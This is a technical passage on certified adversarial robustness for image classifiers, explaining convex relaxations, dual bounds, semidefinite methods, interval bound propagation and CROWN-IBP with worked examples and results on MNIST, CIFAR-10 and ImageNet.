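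Both units are off at x = −0.5, so the gradient there is zero. A gradient attack that starts at that point never moves and returns 0.8 as the lowest margin. It would have reached 0.3 from any positive starting point.

Interval bounds err in the other direction. They bound each unit separately, with p between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 0.5, and then combine the worst ends of these ranges, which gives a margin of 0.8 − 1 + 0 = −0.2. No input produces this combination, since p = 1 requires x = 1 and q = 0 requires x to be at most 0.5. Because the intervals treat each unit as if it could receive a different input, they fail to prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

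### The adversarial polytope

Wong and Kolter define the adversarial polytope as the set of all final-layer outputs that the network can produce from perturbations within the allowed ball. For a ten-class classifier, each point in the set is a list of ten class scores. An input is robust if the correct class has the highest score at every point.

The set is hard to search because it is generally not convex. Suppose the small network output the pair (p, q) instead of a margin. As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair stays at (0, 0) until x = 0, then moves to (0.5, 0) and then diagonally to (1, 0.5). The midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.25), which no input produces.

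A convex outer bound is a convex set that contains the whole polytope, so an input is robust if the correct class has the highest score at every point in the set. If another class scores higher at some point, the test is inconclusive, because that point may be one that no input can reach.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

A ReLU takes an input ẑ and outputs z = max(0, ẑ). If ẑ is known to lie between l and u, then z is always 0 when u ≤ 0 and always equals ẑ when l ≥ 0. In both cases the ReLU is linear over the whole ball and needs no approximation.

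If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable and its graph has a bend at 0. The smallest convex set that contains the graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(\hat z - l)}{u-l}$$

The first two are the lower edges, which follow the ReLU. The third is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. According to Wong and Kolter, Ehlers used the same triangle in 2017 as one step of an exact verifier.

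In the small network, ẑ ranges from −1 to 1 for the first unit, so the upper edge of its triangle gives p ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second unit, ẑ ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the upper edge gives q ≤ (x + 1)/4. The triangles are loosest at the bend, where ẑ = 0. At x = 0, the first unit outputs 0, but its triangle allows any value up to 0.5.

### One linear program for each rival class

Once triangles replace the unstable ReLUs, every remaining condition is linear. Number the layers from the input, z₁, to the class scores, ẑ_k. For a correct class y and a rival class j, the lowest margin over the outer set is the answer to

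$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & (\hat z_k)_y - (\hat z_k)_j\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x-\varepsilon \le z_1 \le x+\varepsilon\\
& \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i \quad\text{for every layer } i\\
& (\hat z,\, z)\ \text{in its triangle for every unstable unit}
\end{aligned}$$

with the exact linear relation for every stable unit. A ten-class problem needs nine such programs per image, and the image is provably robust if all nine minima are positive.

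In the small network the program minimises the margin, 0.8 − p + q, so the solution puts p on its upper edge and q on its lower edges. Substituting these edges gives 0.8 − (x + 1)/2 + max(0, x − 0.5), which is lowest at x = 0.5, where p = 0.75, q = 0 and the margin is 0.05. The true network has p = 0.5 at that input, so no perturbation reaches this solution, but its positive margin is still enough to prove robustness. The linear program succeeds where the intervals failed because both units have to share the same x.

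These linear programs take a lot of computation for real networks. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, and each adds variables and constraints. Training it for 100 epochs on 60,000 images, with one program for each of an image's nine incorrect classes, would require solving 54 million linear programs.

### The dual as a modified backward pass

Every minimisation linear program has a dual, which is a maximisation program. The two optimal values are equal when they exist, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A method that quickly produces a decent feasible dual solution can therefore bound the minimum without solving either program. Wong and Kolter showed that a backward pass through the network produces such a solution.

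The pass starts from the margin and works towards the input. At each layer it keeps a linear function of that layer's values that never exceeds the margin. Let ĝ be the coefficient that this function puts on a unit's output z. To get past the ReLU, the pass has to replace ĝz with some gẑ plus a constant that is never larger than ĝz, and the triangle supplies the replacement:

- If the unit is always on, g = ĝ. If it is always off, g = 0.
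- If the unit is unstable and ĝ is negative, the margin falls as z rises, so the worst case is the triangle's upper edge. That gives g = ĝ·u/(u − l) and adds the negative constant −gl.
- If the unit is unstable and ĝ is positive, the worst case is on the lower edges. Since z is at least 0 and at least ẑ, it is also at least αẑ for any α between 0 and 1. That gives g = αĝ and adds no constant.

Linear layers need no approximation. The pass multiplies the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix, as backpropagation does, and adds each bias times its coefficient to the constant. At the input it has a linear function of the pixels, and the adversary's best move against a linear function takes away ε times the l1 norm of the coefficients, as with the linear classifier. The complete bound is

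$$J \;=\; \hat g_1\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|\hat g_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_i g_{i+1}\cdot b_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable units}} l\,\max(0,-g)$$

where ĝ₁ holds the coefficients on the pixels. Wong and Kolter write the same formula with ν = −g. In the language of duality, each inequality of the triangle has a multiplier, and α is the share of the lower edges' weight that goes to z ≥ ẑ instead of z ≥ 0. (At one step of their appendix they print the multiplier for z ≥ 0 where the one for z ≥ ẑ belongs. The final formula is unaffected, since α can take any value from 0 to 1.)

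Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) for every unstable unit. On the small network the arithmetic is:

1. The margin puts a coefficient of −1 on p and +1 on q, and the constant is 0.8.
2. The first unit has a negative coefficient and u/(u − l) = 1/2. Its new coefficient is −0.5, and it adds l × 0.5 = −0.5 to the constant.
3. The second unit has a positive coefficient and α = 0.5/2 = 0.25. Its new coefficient is 0.25.
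4. The second unit's bias of −0.5 adds 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125 to the constant.
5. Both units read x with weight 1, so the coefficient on x is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. With ε = 1, the adversary takes away another 0.25.

The result is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.075. The pass gives the line 0.175 − 0.25x, which lies below the true margin everywhere between −1 and 1, and J is its minimum on that interval. This bound is better than the −0.2 from intervals, but it is still slightly too low to prove robustness, which the linear program would have done.

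### The choice of α

The shortfall comes entirely from α on the second unit. With α = 0.5, that unit's coefficient is 0.5, the two units cancel, and the coefficient on x is 0. The bound is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05, the same as the linear program's answer. The bound is worse with α = 0, which gives −0.2 (the interval result), and with α = 1, which gives −0.7.

Fixing α at u/(u − l) still has a large computational advantage, because the rule for an unstable unit is then the same whether ĝ is positive or negative. Each ReLU becomes a multiplication by a fixed number (0, 1 or u/(u − l)), so the whole backward pass is a chain of matrix products that works for any output. This α also makes the lower line parallel to the triangle's upper edge.

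Other researchers derived the same bound in a different way. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) notes that Wong and Kolter's objective is identical to Fast-Lin, and that the later CROWN method differs only in its lower slope, which it sets separately for each unit. CROWN's bounds are usually tighter, but its slopes depend on which output is being bounded, so it needs a separate copy of the matrices for every neuron whose range it computes. CROWN is not always better, though. It uses a lower slope of 0 for a unit whose input range is mostly negative, which gives a bound of −0.2 on the small network.

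Wong and Kolter also justify their choice mathematically, arguing from a single unit that u/(u − l) is the largest α that does not loosen the bound. The small network, where the units act together, is a counterexample because doubling α from 0.25 to 0.5 tightens the bound by 0.125.

Current verifiers usually search for good slopes. α-CROWN, which goes back to *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats every α as a parameter and improves it by gradient steps on the bound. On the small network, the bound rises by 0.5 per unit of α until α = 0.5, so the search would easily find the best value. Each gradient step takes one full backward pass, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). *Beta-CROWN* (2021) points out that also optimising the slopes used to compute the hidden-unit bounds can give a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps those bounds fixed.

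### Bounds for the hidden units, one layer at a time

The triangles depend on l and u, which must be computed for every hidden unit before the backward pass can start. In the first hidden layer, the formula for a linear classifier gives l and u exactly.

For the second hidden layer, Wong and Kolter treat each unit's input as though it were the network's output. A backward pass from that unit gives its lower bound, and a pass with the sign reversed gives its upper bound. These bounds determine the triangles for the second layer, and the method uses those triangles to bound the third layer, and so on up to the class scores. Since the backward pass is linear, the algorithm can store the products from earlier layers and extend them by one multiplication per layer.

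Errors in these ranges matter more than their size suggests, because they can make a stable ReLU look unstable. Suppose the small network's margin fed into another ReLU. The true range of that input is 0.3 to 0.8, so the new unit would always be on. The fast dual gives a range of −0.075 to 1.3, so the method would put a triangle around a ReLU that is linear over its true range. A lower bound of 0.05 would have avoided this.

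Even so, the bounds can be far tighter than interval bounds in a deeper network. Wong and Kolter built a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, and let the inputs vary by 0.05. The first output's true range was 1.81 to 1.85, while interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47. The convex outer set closely matched the true set of outputs.

This step takes most of the computation. To compute the l1 norm in the formula, the algorithm must find each coefficient on each pixel separately, so it passes one vector through the network for every input dimension and another for every unstable unit. This takes at least 784 vectors for an MNIST image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Wong and Kolter call this the worst-scaling part of their approach and rule out using the approach on ImageNet. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong,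 Metzen and colleagues (2018) say the computation grows quadratically with the number of hidden units in the worst case, and they use random projections to make the growth linear.

### The robust loss and the certificate

To train on the bound, Wong and Kolter compute J for every rival class and put the results into the ordinary loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so the correct class can have score 0 and each rival j the score −J_j:

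$$\text{robust loss} \;=\; \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{-J_j}\Big)$$

No allowed perturbation can produce a higher loss than this, because cross-entropy rises with every rival class's score and −J_j is at least as high as rival j's score can get. If the bounds against two rivals are 0.5 and −0.1, the robust loss is log(1 + 0.61 + 1.11), or about 1.0. Combining the bounds makes the result somewhat looser, since the two rivals may reach their highest scores under different perturbations.

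The bounds, including the l and u of the hidden layers, are differentiable functions of the weights, so standard optimisers can minimise the robust loss. They can do so both by raising the true margins and by changing the network so that fewer units are unstable and the bound is tighter.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, give a reason to prefer an upper bound on the loss. When an attack fails to find the worst perturbation, the training loss is too low, which can draw the optimiser towards weights that merely defeat the attack. With an upper bound, the optimiser tends to move away from weights where the bound is loose, because the training loss there is too high.

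An image has a certificate if all its bounds under the trained network are positive. The certified error is the share of test images without a certificate, and no attack within the threat model can cause a higher error on that test set. A user can also search for the largest ε at which an image still has a certificate. The table shows these calculations for the small network, with l and u recomputed for each ε in the last column.

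| Method | Lowest margin at ε = 1 | Loss at that margin | Largest ε with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack from x = −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.37 | none |
| Exact minimum | 0.3 | 0.55 | no limit |
| Linear program | 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Fast dual, α = u/(u − l) | −0.075 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Intervals | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The certificate can also help detect attacks on a deployed network, when the correct label is unknown. Wong and Kolter compute the bound for the class the network predicts and flag the input if the bound cannot rule out a different prediction within ε. If someone alters a correctly classified image by at most ε and the network misclassifies the result, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different predicted class, so the altered image cannot be certified. The test therefore catches every such attack, but it also flags harmless inputs near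 a class boundary.

### What the method achieved in 2018

Wong and Kolter's main experiment used a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels and a fully connected layer of 100 units before the class scores. They also trained on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format, and on a dataset of human activities recorded by sensors. The table gives error rates.

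| Dataset | ε | Trained on | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary loss | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary loss | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | ordinary loss | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
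| Human activity | 0.05 | robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

Wong and Kolter used the method to prove that 94.2% of MNIST test images were both correctly classified and robust. They believed their network was by far the largest anyone had verified. Training for 100 epochs took about 5 hours on a single GPU, which they estimated was two to three orders of magnitude more than ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell slightly on MNIST, but clean error more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST. They saw no overfitting on Fashion-MNIST and suspected that the network was too small for the task.

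Some random initialisations never converged when ε was 0.1 from the start, but all of these did converge when ε started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs.

PGD and the certified bound placed the true error on MNIST between 4.11% and 5.82%. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed it exactly, using a verifier that gives each unstable ReLU a binary variable for off or on and searches the combinations. The verifier reached a definite answer for every test image, and the error was 4.38%. PGD had missed 0.27 percentage points of error, and the certified bound was 1.44 points too high. They measured a clean error of 1.89%, slightly above the published 1.80%. With the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 0.3, PGD found 22.70% error, the exact figure was 25.79%, and the bound was 35.03%, so both estimates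 were less accurate at the larger ε.

The exact search was feasible because training had left few unstable units. Tjeng and colleagues counted an average of 121 per image among the 4,804 ReLUs, and their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. In a network with the same architecture trained on PGD attacks, 546 units were unstable and the average time was 136 seconds. Wong and Kolter found that most stable units in the first and last hidden layers were permanently off. Many of the convolutional filters were nearly empty, which they attribute to the l1 term in the bound.

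The PGD-trained network had a clean error of 0.96%, about half that of the certified network. Its error under PGD was 4.10%, nearly the same as the certified network's. But with a limit of 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues could only show that its true error was between 4.21% and 7.21%. For a network of this size, certified training lowered clean accuracy somewhat and did not make attacks noticeably less successful, but it let a verifier prove robustness quickly.

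The bound is of little use on networks that were not trained with it. All the ordinary image classifiers in the table have a certified error of 100%, although PGD found no adversarial example for almost a fifth of the images. Wong, Metzen and colleagues later lowered the certified error on MNIST to 3.1% by combining several networks in a cascade, but this raised the clean error.

### Semidefinite relaxation

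At about the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues developed a certified training method based on a different convex relaxation. They started from the fact that the margin cannot fall by more than ε times the largest l1 norm of its gradient within the ball.

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum over the hidden units. Each unit that is on contributes its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and allow values in between. Let W_{ij} be the weight from pixel j to unit i and vᵢ the weight that the margin puts on unit i. The l1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with a vector t whose entries lie between −1 and 1, so the gradient's norm is at most

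$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;\; t\in[-1,1]^d}\;\; \sum_{i,j} v_i\, W_{ij}\, s_i\, t_j$$

for m hidden units and d pixels. Every term multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem similar to MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. MAXCUT has a well-known convex approximation. It replaces the table of all pairwise products with a matrix P that only has to be positive semidefinite, meaning that no vector a makes aᵀPa negative, and whose diagonal entries are at most 1. Raghunathan and colleagues applied the same relaxation to the gradient.

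The matrix has an entry for the product of every pair of unknowns, so it can capture how units act together, whereas the triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately. But a second hidden layer would add its own on-or-off variables, so each term would multiply at least three unknowns, and the matrix has no entries for such products. The method was therefore limited to networks with one hidden layer, which the papers call two-layer networks.

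The bound also does not account for where in the ball the gradient is large. In the worked example, the slope is steepest, with size 1, when the first unit is on and the second is off. The bound is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, no better than intervals, because it applies this slope over the whole distance from 0 to 1, while the margin has it only between 0 and 0.5.

Raghunathan and colleagues also used duality for training. The dual of their problem requires computing only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and any choice of dual variables gives a valid bound, so they could train those variables alongside the weights. The relaxation depends on the weights but not on the image, so a ten-class network needs only 45 of these problems, one for each pair of classes. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network with 500 hidden units reached 4.2% clean error and 35% certified error.

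Much of the difference between 35% and Wong and Kolter's 5.82% comes from the network. When they trained a network with the same 500 hidden units, its certified error was 26%. Each bound was nearly useless on the network trained with the other. On the network trained with the semidefinite bound, the linear-programming bound gave a certified error of 99%, although PGD succeeded on only 15% of images. On the network trained with the linear-programming bound, the semidefinite bound gave 93%, although PGD succeeded on only 22%.

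Later the same year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) removed the restriction on depth by relaxing the ReLU itself. The ReLU's output z = max(0, ẑ) is the only number that satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, so a matrix of pairwise products can express it in any layer.

In one of their examples, two inputs lie between −ε and ε, and two units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The largest possible sum of the two outputs is 2ε, but the triangles give a bound of 3ε because each unit can reach the upper edge of its triangle regardless of the other. A lemma in the paper shows that the semidefinite bound is at most 2.83ε. The gap between the triangle and semidefinite bounds can widen as the network grows. For random weights of ±1, with m hidden units and d inputs,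 they proved that the linear program's value is at least md/2, while the semidefinite program's value grows only in proportion to m√d + d√m.

They tested the new relaxation on a network with three hidden layers, trained against PGD attacks without using any bound. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, PGD achieved 9% error and the semidefinite relaxation proved that no attack could raise the error above 18%, while the linear program gave no guarantee. The linear program used interval bounds for the hidden units, which are looser than the ones Wong and Kolter compute, so the comparison exaggerates its weakness. The semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. At that speed, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take almost three years, so the relaxation was practical only for checking trained networks.

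## Making the bounds affordable for larger networks

Wong and Kolter's dual bound needs a separate vector for each pixel and each unstable ReLU, so doubling the number of hidden units can quadruple the computation. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong and colleagues tried the exact method on a single convolutional layer and ran out of GPU memory at about 50,000 hidden units.

Researchers first kept this bound and used randomized estimates for the terms that were slow to compute. Later methods replaced the bounds on the hidden units with plain intervals, which take far less computation.

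### Estimating the bound with random vectors

The expensive terms are sums of absolute values, such as the l1 norm of the coefficients on the pixels. Wong and colleagues estimate these sums without finding the individual coefficients. They use the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. If the entries of a random vector r are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the dot product v·r behaves like a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by ‖v‖₁. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has median 1, so for random vectors r₁ to r_k

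$$\|v\|_1 \;\approx\; \mathrm{median}\big(|v\cdot r_1|,\;\dots,\;|v\cdot r_k|\big)$$

The vector v = (3, −2, 1) has an l1 norm of 6. Its dot products with the three random vectors (0.5, −1, 2), (−0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and (2, −0.5, 1) are 5.5, −1.5 and 8, and the median of their absolute values is 5.5.

Because the pass through the relaxed network is linear, sending r through it gives v·r without computing v explicitly. On CIFAR-10, 50 random vectors can replace the 3,072 that the pixels would need. The correction for unstable ReLUs contains terms of the form max(0, −g), which equal (|g| − g)/2. The algorithm estimates the absolute values with random vectors and computes the remaining sum exactly with one more vector. Training also needs less memory, because the gradient flows only through the median entries. In the single-layer test, the estimate took 0.96 seconds for 4.2 million hidden units.

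The estimate is no longer a guaranteed bound. In the example it was 5.5 instead of 6, which understates what the adversary can do, so the training loss can fall below the true worst case. This matters little during training, and Wong and colleagues restore the guarantee at test time by computing the bound exactly, which is easier then because the program no longer has to store gradients. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the small network reached a certified error of 4.48% when trained on exact bounds and 4.99% with 50 random vectors. Training with only 10 vectors gave a comparable test error and took less than a minute per epoch and under 700 MB of memory.

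For networks too large for exact bounds even at test time, Wong and colleagues describe a certificate that holds with high probability. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, enlarges the result by a safety factor and takes the largest of several estimates. A certificate for the small MNIST network depends on 6,572 estimated quantities. For all these estimates to hold at once with 99% probability, each needs ten groups of 200 random vectors. Those 2,000 vectors far outnumber the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so this version is useful only for much larger inputs and networks.

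### Networks with skip connections

Wong and Kolter's bound applied only to a plain chain of layers, which excluded residual networks. Wong and colleagues gave each operation its own "dual layer", a rule for carrying coefficients backwards through it, and showed that a program can assemble these rules for any architecture. Linear layers and ReLUs keep Wong and Kolter's rules. A skip connection stays in place but runs in the opposite direction, so the coefficients from the two paths add where the paths meet.

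Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using statistics from the current minibatch, is harder to include in the bound because it makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the minibatch. Wong and colleagues treat the statistics as constants. They found that batch normalisation can speed up convergence but loosens the bound, because it centres the ReLU inputs near zero, where the triangle relaxations are loosest.

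### What the larger networks cost and achieved

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for single networks, trained with 50 random vectors. The small network has the layout that Wong and Kolter used on MNIST. The large one has four convolutional and two fully connected layers before the class scores, and the residual one has four residual blocks.

| | Small | Large | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 6,244 | 62,464 | 107,496 |
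| Parameters | 214,918 | 2,466,858 | 4,214,850 |
| Seconds per epoch | 48 | 466 | 1,685 |
| Certified error, ε = 2/255 | 52.75% | 46.59% | 46.11% |
| Clean error, ε = 2/255 | 38.91% | 31.28% | 31.72% |
| Certified error, ε = 8/255 | 79.25% | 83.43% | 78.22% |
| Clean error, ε = 8/255 | 72.24% | 80.56% | 71.33% |

The residual network has 17 times as many hidden units as the small one but takes 35 times as long per epoch, although Wong and colleagues describe the cost as linear in hidden units. Depth probably accounts for much of the difference. Their algorithm starts a new set of random vectors at the input and at every ReLU layer, and each set passes through all the layers after it. The second layer of weights therefore handles two sets, the third three, and so on. The small network has four layers of weights, the large one has seven, and the residual one has about eleven, judging by its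 unit count, so the average layer handles 2.5, 4 and 6 sets respectively. Multiplying the 17-fold increase in units by 6/2.5 predicts a 41-fold increase in time, not far from the actual 35. The cost therefore grows linearly with width but faster than linearly with depth.

The same calculation is less accurate for each step taken separately. It predicts a 16-fold increase from the small to the large network, but the time rose only 9.7-fold, perhaps because the small network leaves much of the GPU idle. From the large to the residual network it predicts a 2.6-fold increase, but the time rose 3.6-fold. Unit counts also predict times poorly across datasets. The corresponding MNIST networks took 74, 667 and 2,174 seconds, each longer than on CIFAR-10, although they have fewer units and MNIST has only a fifth more training images.

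At ε = 2/255, the large network's certified error was 6 points lower than the small network's. The residual network's was only another half point lower, and it took 3.6 times as much computation. At 8/255, the residual network improved on the small one by only 1 point, and the large network did 4 points worse than the small one. All three misclassified more than 70% of unperturbed images at this radius. The pattern was similar on MNIST, where the large network had lower certified error than the small one at ε = 0.1 (3.67% against 4.99%) but higher at ε = 0.3 (45.66% against 43.10%).

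### Over-regularisation and cascades

Wong and colleagues attribute these results to over-regularisation. In a network with one hidden layer, the bound subtracts ε times the l1 norm of the product of the two weight matrices, after scaling down the unstable units. Training on the bound therefore acts like an l1 penalty of strength ε on the weights. They found that many weights and entire filters had become exactly zero, so the larger networks were not using their extra capacity.

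Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide further evidence in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They trained a four-layer MNIST network with the projection method while raising ε from 0 to 0.3, and measured the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. The weights did not grow, and at around ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the certified error began to rise. With their own method, described below, the weights kept growing and the error rose much less. This evidence comes from a single small network, and they present over-regularisation as a conjecture.

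Wong and colleagues tried to recover the lost capacity with a cascade, a sequence of networks, each trained only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time the cascade runs the networks in order and returns the first certified prediction. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a cascade of residual networks lowered the certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the clean error from 31.72% to 35.93%. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a cascade of large networks lowered the certified error by only 0.25 points, while the clean error nearly tripled from 1.08% to 3.18%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the single networks performed poorly, cascades slightly lowered the clean error as well.

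The certified figures for cascades are also less reliable than those for single networks, because a perturbation can change which network's prediction the cascade uses. Suppose the input is a single number with clean value 0, ε = 1 and the correct class is B. The first network predicts A above −0.5 and B below it, so at 0 it wrongly predicts A but cannot certify that prediction. The cascade therefore uses the second network, which predicts B everywhere and certifies it. If the adversary moves the input to 0.8, every point within 1 of the new input is above −0.5, so the first network certifies A and the cascade returns the wrong class, even though the second network's certificate at 0 still holds.

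### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes one lower and one upper bound for every unit in a single sweep from the pixels to the class scores, with no backward passes. The idea was not new, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that, with a suitable loss and training schedule, IBP could beat methods that used much tighter bounds.

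The efficient way to take intervals through a linear layer is to describe each one by its centre μ and radius r. With weights W and biases b, the new centres and radii are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The centre moves as an ordinary input would, and the radii add up because the bound assumes that every input takes its worst value at once. For a ReLU, the method converts to the two ends μ − r and μ + r, applies the ReLU to each and converts back.

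In the small network of the previous section, x has centre 0 and radius 1. The inputs to the two units then have centres 0 and −0.5, both with radius 1, so they range from −1 to 1 and from −1.5 to 0.5. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, so the centres are 0.5 and 0.25, and the radii are the same. The margin has centre 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.55 and radius 0.75, which gives the lower bound of −0.2 found earlier.

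Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound at the end of the network by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that forms the margin. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores h and a rival scores h − 0.1. Bounding the two scores separately guarantees only that the margin is at least 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Subtracting the weights first cancels h and gives the true margin of 0.1.

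Computing the IBP bound takes two matrix multiplications per linear layer, or about as much computation as two forward passes. On the small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for certified training with IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with a 7-step PGD attack and about 120 for the projection method with 50 random vectors.

Interval bounds are extremely loose on an untrained network, so Gowal and colleagues start training with ε = 0 and raise it slowly. They also use only the ordinary loss at first and reduce its weight to one half by the end. An ablation confirmed that the gradual increase in ε was necessary.

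The savings let them train much larger networks, including a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. They could not get the projection method to run at that size. They reported a certified error of 67.96% at ε = 8/255, about 10 points lower than that of the residual network of Wong and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, who contacted them, that result required an extra PGD training loss that the paper had not described. Without it, the certified error was 72.91%, still a clear improvement. At ε = 2/255, IBP did worse than the projection method.

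Gowal and colleagues also trained the first ImageNet classifier with a nontrivial certificate, using images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and ε = 1/255. The network, a WideResNet with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, had a certified error of 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for always guessing the same class. The certificate therefore covers only 6% of the images. The network's clean error was 84.04%, while PGD training gave 51.52% clean error and 70.03% error under PGD, with no certificate.

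### A tighter last step: CROWN-IBP

Most of the computation in the dual bound goes into bounding the hidden units, since there is only one final margin per rival class. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in CROWN-IBP, which first computes intervals for all hidden units with IBP. It then uses those intervals to set the lines that bound each unstable ReLU, and runs a single backward pass from the margins with CROWN's adaptive slopes.

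CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row of coefficients for each class, so it takes about as much work as one forward pass per class. Ordinary CROWN computes every hidden unit's bounds with backward passes, which takes roughly as much work as one forward pass per hidden unit. For a ten-class network with five layers of 1,000 units, that is about 5,000 forward passes instead of 10. On a small MNIST network, CROWN-IBP was 8 times faster than even the projection method with 50 random vectors, and used a quarter of the memory.

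A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so training can mix the IBP and CROWN-IBP margins in any proportion. Zhang and colleagues usually start with CROWN-IBP alone, when intervals are loosest, and shift to pure IBP as ε reaches its final value. After that, each step takes no more computation than IBP. On CIFAR-10, the backward pass was needed for only 1,600 of the 3,200 epochs, though the full run still used 32 TPU cores.

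At ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP lowered the certified error on the large CIFAR-10 network to 66.94%, compared with 70.81% for the best IBP run in the same setup. At ε = 2/255, training used the CROWN-IBP bound throughout and reached a certified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.19% for IBP. This is nearly the same as the 46.11% of the residual network trained with random projections, and the clean error was about 3 points lower.

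### Removing the dependence on the number of classes

One backward pass per class is practical for CIFAR-10's 10 classes, but Tiny-ImageNet has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this dependence on the number of classes with a technique called loss fusion. It treats the training loss as the network's output and bounds that single number directly, instead of bounding every margin and then computing the loss from those bounds. The backward pass then carries one row of coefficients, however many classes there are.

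Loss fusion has to relax the exponentials in cross-entropy as well as the ReLUs, which can loosen the bound. In return, it bounds all the rival classes under one shared perturbation, whereas separate margin bounds allow a different perturbation for each class. Xu and colleagues report that training became about a hundred times more efficient. They were the first to train with linear relaxations on Tiny-ImageNet and on reduced-size ImageNet.

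Their software also extends the idea of dual layers to any computation that can be written as a graph of operations. It works backwards through the graph, processing each operation only after it has the coefficients from everything downstream. They used it to train DenseNets, ResNeXts and Transformers without deriving the bounds by hand for each architecture.

The table compares the work needed to bound one image during training, before computing gradients with respect to the weights.

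| Method | Work for the bound | Effect of more classes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dual bound | One vector per pixel and per unstable ReLU | Small |
| Dual bound with random projections | About 50 vectors from the input and from each ReLU layer | Small |
| IBP | About two forward passes | Last layer only |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP plus one backward pass per class | Nearly proportional |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | IBP plus one backward pass | Last layer only |

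### Faster verification, and the size of certified networks in 2026

Backward passes for every hidden unit remain useful for checking a finished network, because their bounds are tighter. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) speeds up these passes without changing the bounds. In a convolutional network most coefficients are zero and many others repeat. Existing tools save work by tracking these patterns, but they repeat the tracking for every image, which leaves the GPU idle while the CPU works. The patterns usually depend on the architecture and not on the weights or the image, so the paper's system, Scepter, works them out once and compiles a program for that architecture.

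Singh and colleagues tested Scepter with DeepPoly, a linear relaxation closely related to CROWN. On average, Scepter ran 5.7 times faster than the software of Xu and colleagues. It also produced bounds for ResNet50, which has 2.9 million neurons, and VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. No competing DeepPoly tool did so for a network with more than 968,000 neurons. The bounds may still be too loose to certify any images. The work concerns verification, but a compiled program that accepts new weights could in principle be used in training too.

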